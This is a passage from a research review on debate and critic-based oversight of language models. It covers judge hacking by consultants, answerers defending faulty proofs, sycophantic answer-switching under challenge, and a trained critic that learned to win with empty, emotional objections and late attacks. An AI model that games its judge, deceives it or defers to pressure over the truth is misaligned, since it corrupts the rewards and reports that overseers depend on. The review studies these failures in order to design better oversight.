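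They then tested whether the models had learned to argue well or only to please one judge. They had GPT-4o, which had not been trained to judge debates, decide the same contests. Across versions of the debater, win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned habits that worked on its own judge but much less on others, which is a sign of judge hacking.

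The comparison has two weaknesses. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share blind spots, so debaters that exploited those blind spots would also produce a high correlation. And if the untrained GPT-4o was as agreeable toward consultants as the untrained GPT-4-Turbo had been, it may have accepted so many of them that differences in skill hardly showed. The change in quoting is firmer evidence that the debaters improved in substance, because measuring it doesn't require a second judge.

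### Is random consultancy a fair opponent?

The nine-point lead over single consultancy is less impressive than it sounds because the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat this kind of consultancy on every type of task they tried, but they conceded that this requirement probably made it a weak baseline. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should instead let the consultant choose its answer and train it to be convincing. If the truth is easier to defend, the consultant will learn to choose it, even if being right is not its goal.

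Roger adds that letting a consultant choose which answer to argue for could sometimes beat debate. Suppose the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly noise, with a slight tendency to favour true answers. A debate settles each question with one noisy comparison, so it is right only slightly more than half the time. But a consultant that has learned from many verdicts which answers tend to convince the judge will consistently choose the true one.

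A researcher from the debate experiments replied that assigning sides at random gives every method the same starting point, so a judge cannot look accurate just by believing a model that is usually right, as one can in OpenTrust. The researcher added that debaters can also choose their answers, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Another reply gave a reason to doubt that the truth is easier to defend when nobody argues back. A judge might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is irrational and, on another day, an equally plausible proof that it is rational, while a judge who sees both proofs together has to choose between them.

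The ensembled result gives a rough answer for these stories. The true answer was more convincing than the false one on 72% of questions, so a consultant that predicted the judge's reactions perfectly and always chose the more convincing answer would be right about that often. The untrained model's own choices were right 66% of the time. An answerer that always chose the winning side of a debate would be right 77% of the time. These figures assume that the arguments stay the same, though further training could change them, but they suggest that debate's advantage over a sensible one-sided reward is nearer five points than nine.

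### What the experiment left open

Ensembled and double consultancy were only tests for consultants that were already trained. Nobody trained a model to do well under either, so the results don't show how well those rewards would work if models were optimized for them. The closest to such training were the one-turn debates, which amount to double consultancy with a zero-sum reward and worked as well as the longer debates.

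The judge was also a more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the story, whereas a supervisor of a stronger AI may have the whole text and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues point out that their version of the task needed certified quotations, because the debater with the false answer could otherwise have invented a different story. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. Most judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the benefit was small or absent on mathematics, science and logic questions with nothing hidden. Results were also mixed in 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which hid no text. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

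The debaters also had no incentive to get better at choosing answers, because they were trained to argue for whichever one they were assigned. In a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the supervisor had become more accurate but that the goal was to make the trained model itself more accurate. Researchers worked on that problem in later training runs. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the answerer write its own solution and used reinforcement learning to train it together with a critic.

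## Judging again after an objection: when it helps a weaker judge

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed extending a rebuttal check beyond one objection, until the judge's opinion settles. One model predicts what a human judge will eventually think about a question. A second model is given the prediction and writes an argument meant to move the judge as far from it as possible, and is rewarded for shifting the prediction. The first model then revises its prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final view, which the trainer uses to score the predictions. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard its opponent. A stable prediction should mean that no argument the opponent can find would change the judge's mind.

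A settled opinion can still be wrong because, as Hubinger concedes, a person might find some false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every reply to it. The opponent must also care only about its next argument, since otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. A commenter on the post objected that the scheme requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the task is to add up N numbers and each argument can cover only two of them. Debaters can narrow their dispute to a single addition in about log N steps, but a judge who has to reach the total without trusting anyone needs about N steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models that trade on claims until the price reflects their collective belief, so the settled price measures agreement among the models.

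### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a much shorter exchange. An answerer solved a problem, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model of the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, with the same answerer and no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, unlike the judge in the New York University experiment, who could not read the story.

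The critic was told that it would lose if it objected to a solution the judge found correct, so it had a reason to be accurate, unlike a critic in a zero-sum debate, which has a reason to object to everything. The critic agreed with 68% to 82% of solutions, depending on the model. No model was trained in this experiment, so it measures how good the verdicts would be as rewards before any model has learned to exploit them.

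The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must then get every cell of a new grid right.

The judges' macro-F1 is the average of one score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The first combines the share of accepted solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. The second does the same for rejected and incorrect solutions.

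The false-positive rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published counts. The number after each Qwen or gpt-oss name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | False-positive rate, consultancy | False-positive rate, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 61% | 33% |
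| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 38% | 43% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, the change was indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points. The first result depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points.

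In the three successful pairings, wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all solutions. The drop is this small only because most solutions were correct to begin with. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the most important error for a reward, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward. But rejecting correct solutions does more harm than that if the judge keeps rejecting the same kind, as the experiment on capitals of former states showed. The judges here did not become stricter with all solutions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions with either a consultant or a critic, but it accepted 61% of wrong ones with a consultant and 33% with a critic. The gap between these acceptance rates, on which a reward depends, grew from about 35 points to 62.

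The improvement looks different when the baseline is a judge that reads only the solution, which is closer to how developers usually collect AI feedback. Reading only the solution, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 percentage points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5. For Qwen3.5-35B, the same addition cut acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points and hardly affected correct ones. So a critic can correct a judge that is too harsh or one that is too trusting, and developers can tell which is happening only by comparing the judge's decisions with known answers.

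### The two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. The judge must also check whether the critic's objection is correct, rather than accept and summarize it.

The critic scored slightly below the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points above it in the smaller Qwen pairing, so these critics had almost nothing to add. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. A critic can fail to help even when checking a solution is easier than finding one. Every answerer model in the experiment checked solutions more accurately (76 to 91%) than it solved problems (60 to 74%), including the models in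 the two pairings where the critic didn't help.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic helped less when the judge was stronger. They replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already serving as answerer and critic, and the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much higher than the 35B judge with only a consultant, but about the same with a critic. Simplifying the judge's prompt also reduced the benefit. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and work through an example itself, and removing such instructions raised the 35B judge's consultancy score by eight points. Some of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the baseline score. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

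Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts to see whether the judges had checked anything. The percentages below are for correct verdicts.

| Judge | Did its own checking, no critic | Did its own checking, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that benefited | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Two programming problems show the difference. In one, the task was to construct a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The answerer's program accepted some totals that are too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the sample inputs, which all worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again itself. It then confirmed that the program failed by building a three-node case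 that neither of the other models had tried.

In the other problem, the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic pointed out that case. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and judged the program correct with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate them, and five pairings are too few to rule out that both simply reflect how capable the models are. No person checked Opus's labels. A judge that blindly copied a better critic would also improve, and to about the critic's score. Checking matters most when the critic is wrong, and in this experiment the critics were usually trying to be right. They objected to correct solutions in only 1 to 2% of puzzles and 3 to 11% of programming problems. If training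 rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected, a judge that copied it could become worse than one with no critic.

When the critics invented faults in programs, it was often because they traced the code incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a step that updated a counter, concluded that a correct program failed, and repeated the same trace after the answerer pointed out the missing step. A judge that doesn't run the code may find such a trace convincing. The judge can also make this kind of mistake without a critic. Qwen3.5-35B once rejected a correct program that both other models had endorsed, citing a bug that the line directly above the supposed fault prevented.

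Critics also expose mistakes in the answer key. In an earlier experiment on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, debate seemed to raise the judge's false-positive rate from 30%, when it read only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, such as one that required three files in the same folder to have the same name. If a test wrongly rejects a valid program, a judge persuaded to accept that program appears to have been fooled. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, so the main experiment used other data.

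### One objection did nearly all the work

The judges that benefited from a critic did not need the later speeches. When Elasky and colleagues showed them only the solution and the critic's opening statement, their macro-F1 did not measurably change, and they gave the same verdict as after the full exchange on 94 to 99% of questions. In the main Qwen pairing, this shorter version used about half as much text. Using two independent consultants without a critic, each defending its own solution, gave no detectable improvement over using one for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller Qwen judge worse.

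When Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, was also given the later speeches, it changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its macro-F1 did not improve. Counting changed verdicts would therefore have overstated how much the rebuttals helped.

These results concern verdicts on models that were not being trained. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful during training, a question also raised by Google DeepMind's experiment with a weakened judge. An answerer trained with rebuttals might learn to write differently even if the rebuttals seldom change the verdict.

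### The same argument persuades more as a follow-up

Trainers can get a verdict after an objection by giving a fresh judge the answer and the objection together, or by challenging a judge that has already committed to a view. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that this choice affects the verdict.

Kim and Khashabi collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had reasoned to different answers. In one condition, a model that had already answered received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up from the user. In the other, the same model saw both pieces of reasoning side by side and chose the more accurate one. The original answer was correct in about half the cases. They also tried follow-ups with half the reasoning removed, with only the rival answer, and with the blunt sentence "The answer should be" followed by a letter.

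The table averages the results over eight models. The last column shows how often a model gave up a wrong answer minus how often it gave up a correct one, in percentage points.

| How the rival answer arrived | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 18 |
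| Follow-up with only the answer, formally worded | 16% | 32% | 15 |
| Follow-up saying what the answer "should be" | 76% | 93% | 17 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when they compared the arguments side by side. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The effect was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up 80% of its correct answers after a follow-up and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. The wording of the request also differed between the conditions, so timing may not explain the whole effect.

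Models abandoned 45% of their correct answers when shown full but mistaken reasoning for a rival answer, compared with 16% when shown only the rival answer in formal wording. In a sample that another model graded, the arguments that succeeded were on average slightly better than the reasoning they replaced, while those that failed were clearly worse, so the models' answers depended partly on the content of the arguments. But the blunt assertion, which gave no reasons, changed more answers than any argument did.

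This would be a serious problem if a developer rewarded a critic for changing the judge's mind. The blunt assertion changed the model's mind 84.5% of the time, against 56.1% for the full argument, so the critic would learn to make blunt assertions, even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Khashabi tested models defending their own answers to a user, which is somewhat different from a judge grading someone else's work. Even so, it is safer to put the solution and the objection into one fresh prompt than to challenge a verdict the judge has just given.

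### Correction or deference

A change of verdict after a rebuttal may measure deference to whoever spoke last. Let the drop be the amount by which an objection lowers the judge's acceptance of an answer. Then

gap after the objection = gap before + (average drop on false answers − average drop on true answers)

A judge that lowers every score by 0.3 after an objection will change many verdicts without improving the reward. If it lowers scores more for true answers than for false ones, the objection makes the reward worse.

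How much a judge knows at the outset also affects whether asking again raises its accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for this. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and k the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only when a is below c/(c + k). With Kim and Khashabi's averages, a full argument sent as a follow-up helps only a model that was right less than about 60% of the time on such disputed questions. Side by side, the limit is about 64%. A model that was right 70% of the time would lose accuracy either way, and would lose more than twice as much with the follow-up.

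Lee's own experiment shows that a judge may change its answer because it has more time to think. The challenge was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no argument. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before answering again, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change within the range of chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A critic could easily get credit for such an improvement even if its objection contributed only another chance to reason.

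Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, isolated the effect of a user's challenge by replaying each conversation with only the challenge deleted. They tested eleven commercial models, six of them on arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge by recalculating. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70 to 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most replies that showed such work ended with the correct answer. When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 98% of the replies in which it showed no work. It also abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish between the two models' behaviour.

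A detailed solution can also make a judge too reluctant to change its answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a step-by-step calculation with one corrupted step and presented it as the model's own earlier answer. Under two challenges, the model abandoned the wrong result 29 and 41 percentage points less often than when it had seen only the result. It still corrected the error in 57% and 38% of its replies.

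A developer can test for these problems on a few questions with known answers. For each solution, the judge should give a verdict after the real objection, after an empty one such as "Are you sure?", and after no objection, with the same amount of reasoning allowed each time. If the empty objection lowers the judge's acceptance as much as the real one does, the judge is not using what the critic wrote. If the real objection lowers acceptance of wrong solutions much more than of right ones, and the empty objection does not, the critic is supplying information that is useful for the reward. The same questions would show whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, which Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring before relying on the check. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, because a critic rewarded for winning may change what it writes.

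## What the extra evaluation costs: the best-of-N debate study

Training a critic to win would show directly how that training changes what it writes, but training runs are expensive, and poorly chosen settings can spoil the result. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research organization Arcadia Alignment used a search to imitate training. They had a model write many answers, critiques and rebuttals, then calculated which ones a player trying to win would choose. They measured the cost of each round of argument and whether it made the chosen answer more likely to be correct.

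### Searching a tree of arguments

For each question, the answerer writes N answers, the critic writes M critiques of each answer, and the answerer writes R rebuttals of each critique. The judge reads every complete debate and says "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The number of texts the debaters must write is

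N + NM + NMR

One question with 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique takes 50 + 2,500 + 50,000 = 52,550 model calls. Gould and colleagues put the cost at about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. The last column of the table divides the $500 evenly over the calls, at just under a cent each.

| Rounds | Texts per question | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
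| Answers only | 50 | $0.50 |
| Answers and critiques | 2,550 | $24 |
| Answers, critiques and rebuttals | 52,550 | $500 |

Adding critiques multiplies the cost by about 50, and adding rebuttals multiplies that total by about 20. Judging adds only about $3, or half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, because the judge (Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model) writes a single word. At these prices, the 28 questions in the main experiment would cost about $14,000.

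With the tree complete, the calculation runs backward from the last round. In the ideal case, the answerer picks the best rebuttal to each critique, the critic picks the critique that still does the most damage, and the answerer picks the answer that survives best:

max over answers, min over critiques, max over rebuttals of J(answer, critique, rebuttal)

Here is a tree with invented scores, two answers and no rebuttals:

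| Answer | Judge's score without a critique | Scores after each of three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

If the answerer only has to get a high score from the judge, it picks the wrong answer. If the critic can pick its strongest critique, the score falls to 0.55 for the correct answer and 0.10 for the wrong one, so the answerer does better with the correct answer.

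Gould and colleagues did not let the players simply take the best of 50. They calculated what would happen on average if a player drew n texts at random from the pool and kept the best. The text ranked k-th from the bottom of a pool of 50 is then chosen with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

When n is 1, every text is equally likely to be chosen, so the player isn't optimizing. When n is 10, the top text has an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five together have a 65% chance. The researchers could therefore increase one player's optimization without changing the other's or generating new texts.

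### What one critique would add to a training run

The tree is designed for research, and most of its cost comes from exploring every combination. In ordinary training, one critique per answer means M = 1 and R = 0, so the formula gives 2N texts. For 50 answers, the models write 100 texts instead of 50, which adds about 50 cents per question at the study's prices. Adding one rebuttal to each critique raises the total to 150. The judge still gives one verdict per answer but has more to read each time.

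Training the critic as well requires generating more texts. Kenton and colleagues avoid branching at every turn by choosing one turn at random for each question, then sampling k texts at that turn and one at every other turn. A question that branches at the answer needs 2k texts, and one that branches at the critique needs k + 1. Training on k answers and k critiques therefore takes about 3k texts, compared with k for a one-sided reward. This estimate leaves out any extra training steps.

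### Search as a stand-in for training

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so using it in place of reinforcement learning needs some justification. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N asymptotically maximizes the same objective as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Best-of-N can also expose a bad judge, as it did when Gao and colleagues used it to optimize against their imitation reward models.

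The two methods cover very different distances, however. Gao and colleagues calculate how far best-of-N shifts the outputs, in KL divergence, as

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 20. They found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger shift to reach the same reward. When they instead compared the two methods at equal scores from the imitation reward, the true rewards followed similar curves, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Gould and colleagues therefore expect the direction of their curves to carry over to training better than the accuracy levels do.

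Extending the search much further soon becomes unaffordable. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of K can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Doubling that limit takes four times the shift, which means raising N from 10 to about 740. A tree with 740 answers and the same number of critiques and rebuttals per answer as before would cost about $7,400 per question.

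Gould and colleagues anticipate the objection that best-of-N resembles a single training step, while actual training takes many. They reply that their search raised the answerer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one training step would, and that best-of-10 was sometimes enough to lower accuracy. They regard success in the search as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

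### Results on programs, puzzles and proofs

The researchers used three tasks with answers that a program can check. LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier version of the grid-puzzle set that Elasky and colleagues used. In miniF2F, the model proves a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers chose 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, which left room to improve. They instructed the critic never to concede that an answer was right.

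This experiment measured how often the answerer chose a correct answer, whereas most earlier debate experiments measured how often the judge was correct. Even if many of the judge's verdicts are wrong, they can still steer the answerer toward better answers.

| Task | Answerer optimized against the judge alone | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Countered the fall | Raised accuracy further |
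| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Raised accuracy | Raised accuracy further |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge hacking | Reduced the hacking | Lowered accuracy, raised win rate |

The critic helped most where the answerer had been exploiting the judge. On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, it lowered the answerer's win rate and raised its accuracy, as a rebuttal check should. It helped less on ARC-AGI-1, where the judge was already a useful guide without a critic.

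The rebuttal's effect on miniF2F is a reason not to add rounds by default. The win rate rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the answerer was successfully defending faulty proofs. The judge had to decide by reading whether each step would pass Lean's checker, and it may have had trouble testing a confident defence of a step.

The same broad pattern appeared with other debaters and judges. It also appeared on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time, so the original selection of hard questions probably did not cause it. But with about ten questions per task, one unusual question can change an average a lot.

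The single-word judge is less realistic than one that reasons before deciding. Gould and colleagues used it because they needed fine-grained scores to rank the answers, and a handful of yes-or-no verdicts would have left many tied. On LiveCodeBench they also let the judge reason and averaged eight verdicts per debate. Accuracy improved when the answerer faced the judge alone, but the other results hardly changed. Critiques from the stronger Sonnet 4.6 helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

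### Whether more thinking would do as well

Critiques and rebuttals add text, and a model often solves more problems when it can write more before answering. If accuracy rises after a developer adds a critic, it might have risen more had the answerer used the same compute to think longer. Gould and colleagues tested this by generating new answers with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, and having the judge score those answers without a critic.

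The extra thinking raised accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking did better on miniF2F. On that task, a developer would have gained more by dropping the critic and letting the answerer work longer.

This control matches the length of one debate, but the full search is far larger. In the version with rebuttals, scoring one answer takes 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals. The comparison therefore shows that the critic's text contributed something that a longer attempt did not, but it can't show that the full search was the best use of $500. Once a model is in use, longer thinking costs money on every question a user asks, while a critic used in training costs nothing more, so even an expensive check could be cheaper for a model that answers millions of questions.

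### How hard the critic has to try

The researchers could also use the search to test directly whether the critic needs as much optimization as the answerer, because they could optimize the answerer while leaving the critic unchanged. Letting the critic choose its best critique of ten, rather than only prompting it, made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, and neither did optimizing the rebuttals.

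This doesn't show that a more strongly optimized critic is useless. As selection gets stronger, the estimates depend more on a few critiques in the pool, so they get noisier just as any benefit should be growing. In some settings accuracy was already close to its ceiling, so a better critic had little to correct. Gould and colleagues suspect that optimizing the critic might matter only once the answerer has learned to beat an ordinary critic, and their search was too weak to produce such an answerer.

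The critics were also at a disadvantage because Sonnet 4.6 was run without hidden reasoning to save money, so the judge could read a critic's whole search for flaws. A critic would often announce and withdraw several faults before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

The effect of optimizing the critic varied across the ten LiveCodeBench problems. It helped on five, mainly because stronger critics more often produced an input on which the program failed. On another, even the best critic could not find such an input, and optimizing it reduced accuracy.

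One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the answerer had guessed a formula from a single sample. For the smallest star with two arms, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and accepted the formula as right by accident, which left the answerer with a score of 0.59. A strong critique calculated 4 and rejected the formula as wrong, which lowered the score to 0.

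The true value is 5. The first step reaches one tip. From there, each trip back through the centre takes two steps and has an even chance of ending at the other tip, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. Both critics had miscalculated. The program was wrong, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the judge reached it by accepting a false calculation. Selecting critiques by how far they lower the score would favour such a calculation just as much if the program were correct.

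### Many critiques or one

Extra critiques let the critic choose a more damaging one and let the judge's scores be averaged over more of them, which reduces the influence of luck. A follow-up comment on the study separates these two effects. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

So the effect of the "unoptimized critic" in the results is the average effect of all 50 critiques in an answer's pool. In the invented tree above, the averages of 0.60 and 0.48 favour the correct answer. If each answer instead received one critique at random, the correct answer would score higher in four of the nine possible pairings, the wrong answer would score higher in four, and they would tie in one.

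So the study supports checking each answer with many ordinary critiques more directly than checking it with one. Training with a single critique per answer still optimizes for the same average score, because luck tends to cancel out over many samples, but the noisier scores slow learning. A critic therefore at least doubles the number of texts, and a developer may need more answers or more critiques to get the benefit seen in the study's search.

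An experiment with images also found that averaging accounts for much of debate's apparent advantage. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which extends the pixel game from 2018, a small judge classifies a picture from four of its 36 squares, which stronger agents choose. Against a frozen judge, a lone consultant named the right class less often the harder it optimized, and its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points across six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, but averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares did nearly as well, trailing debate by at most 2.9 points.

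The same experiment then trained the judge on each protocol and gave every protocol the same budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy under these conditions. Averaging may compete less well with debate in tasks that depend on finding the right evidence, because random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot, whereas random squares of a picture usually point to the right class.

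### Tricks that work on every question

The search treats each question separately, so it can pick an answer that happens to fool the judge, but nothing carries over to the next question. In training, a phrase that wins undeserved approval on a few problems becomes more likely on all of them, and the model can refine it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that such universal judge hacking could not emerge in their setup, so their results may make a fixed critic look safer than it would be in training.

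Google DeepMind's training experiments somewhat support this concern. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the answerer. The models and tasks differed from those in the search, so the lack of transfer between questions is only one possible explanation for the differing results.

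## A critic that learned to win with empty objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a critic alongside the answerer, and the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. The answerer still got better at mathematics, and with a weak judge it improved more than an answerer trained without a critic. Carro and colleagues cite both findings and still regard judge exploitation as an open problem for debate training.

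### Four ways to train the same model

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The answerer and critic were both Qwen3-30B. The judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Wells and colleagues kept fixed during training. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B was also the judge.

| Setup | What the models write | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
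| Ground-truth reward | Solution | The known answer |
| Consultancy | Solution | The judge |
| Two-turn debate | Solution, objection | The judge |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, objection, reply, critic's closing statement | The judge |

Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each. The trainers compared each answerer's reward with the average for the eight answerers on that question, and did the same separately for the critics. They estimated that 100 steps of four-turn debate would cost about $250. The published curves come from a single run of each of the four setups. Running all four three times would have cost around $3,000.

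Wells and colleagues expected the ground-truth reward to produce the best answerer and consultancy the worst. With the Llama judge, accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four setups, and both debate setups finished between ground truth and consultancy. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were too close to rank. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

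### How the critic won

After about 50 steps of four-turn debate, the Llama judge's verdicts began to agree with the ground truth much less often, mainly because it was rejecting more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It repeated that a solution was incomplete, or that it fell short of a full proof. The second complaint may be true of a short solution, but the researchers measured only whether the final answer was right. In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then attack it in the closing statement. By then, the answerer had used its only reply on an objection that barely existed. The critic learned to do this even though the prompts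 included a note encouraging the debaters to seek the truth.

Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's empty objections to two features of the game. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, and nothing in the reward favours honesty. The critic also speaks last in both formats, so its final claims go unanswered.

The easy questions probably made the first problem worse, although the researchers did not test this. Suppose the answerer is right on 90 of 100 questions. A critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 10 debates. If empty objections succeed against 70% of correct solutions, the critic can win another 63 by using them. If the answerer is right on only 60 questions, the critic can win up to 40 debates with honest objections and 42 with empty ones. So as the answerer improves, a larger share of the critic's reward has to come from misleading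 the judge.

### Why the answerer could still improve

Wells and colleagues suggest that an answerer still has reason to write the best solution it can, even if the judge will probably reject it. This may be because their method compares each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same question, so a critic that lowers every score may leave the ranking intact. This explanation is an inference that they did not test.

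Let T again be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. If a fraction c of the eight solutions are correct, their average reward should be cT + (1 − c)F. Subtracting that average gives

correct solution: (1 − c)(T − F)

wrong solution: −c(T − F)

The result no longer depends on the judge's general harshness, only on the gap T − F. The table uses invented numbers. The middle columns assume half of the eight solutions are correct, and the last column assumes the answerer is right 80% of the time overall.

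| Critic | T | F | Correct solution, relative to average | Wrong solution, relative to average | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 82% |
| Harsh, but more damaging to wrong solutions | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 43% |
| Gets nearly everything rejected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 21% |
| More damaging to correct solutions | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 24% |

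In the second row, the judge does worse than chance, yet training still pushes the answerer toward correct solutions at more than half the original strength. In the last row, the judge is slightly more accurate than in the row above, but training makes the answerer worse. A falling accuracy curve like the one Wells and colleagues published therefore can't show by itself whether the reward still favors correct solutions.

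The same formula appears in research on faulty answer checkers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and note that the learning signal is multiplied by exactly the gap when trainers subtract the group's average reward, as Wells and colleagues did. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how accuracy changes during training. In their model, accuracy rises when the gap is positive, stalls when it is zero and falls when it is negative, while the size of the gap affects only the speed. They then used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and accuracy again switched between rising and falling at a gap of zero.

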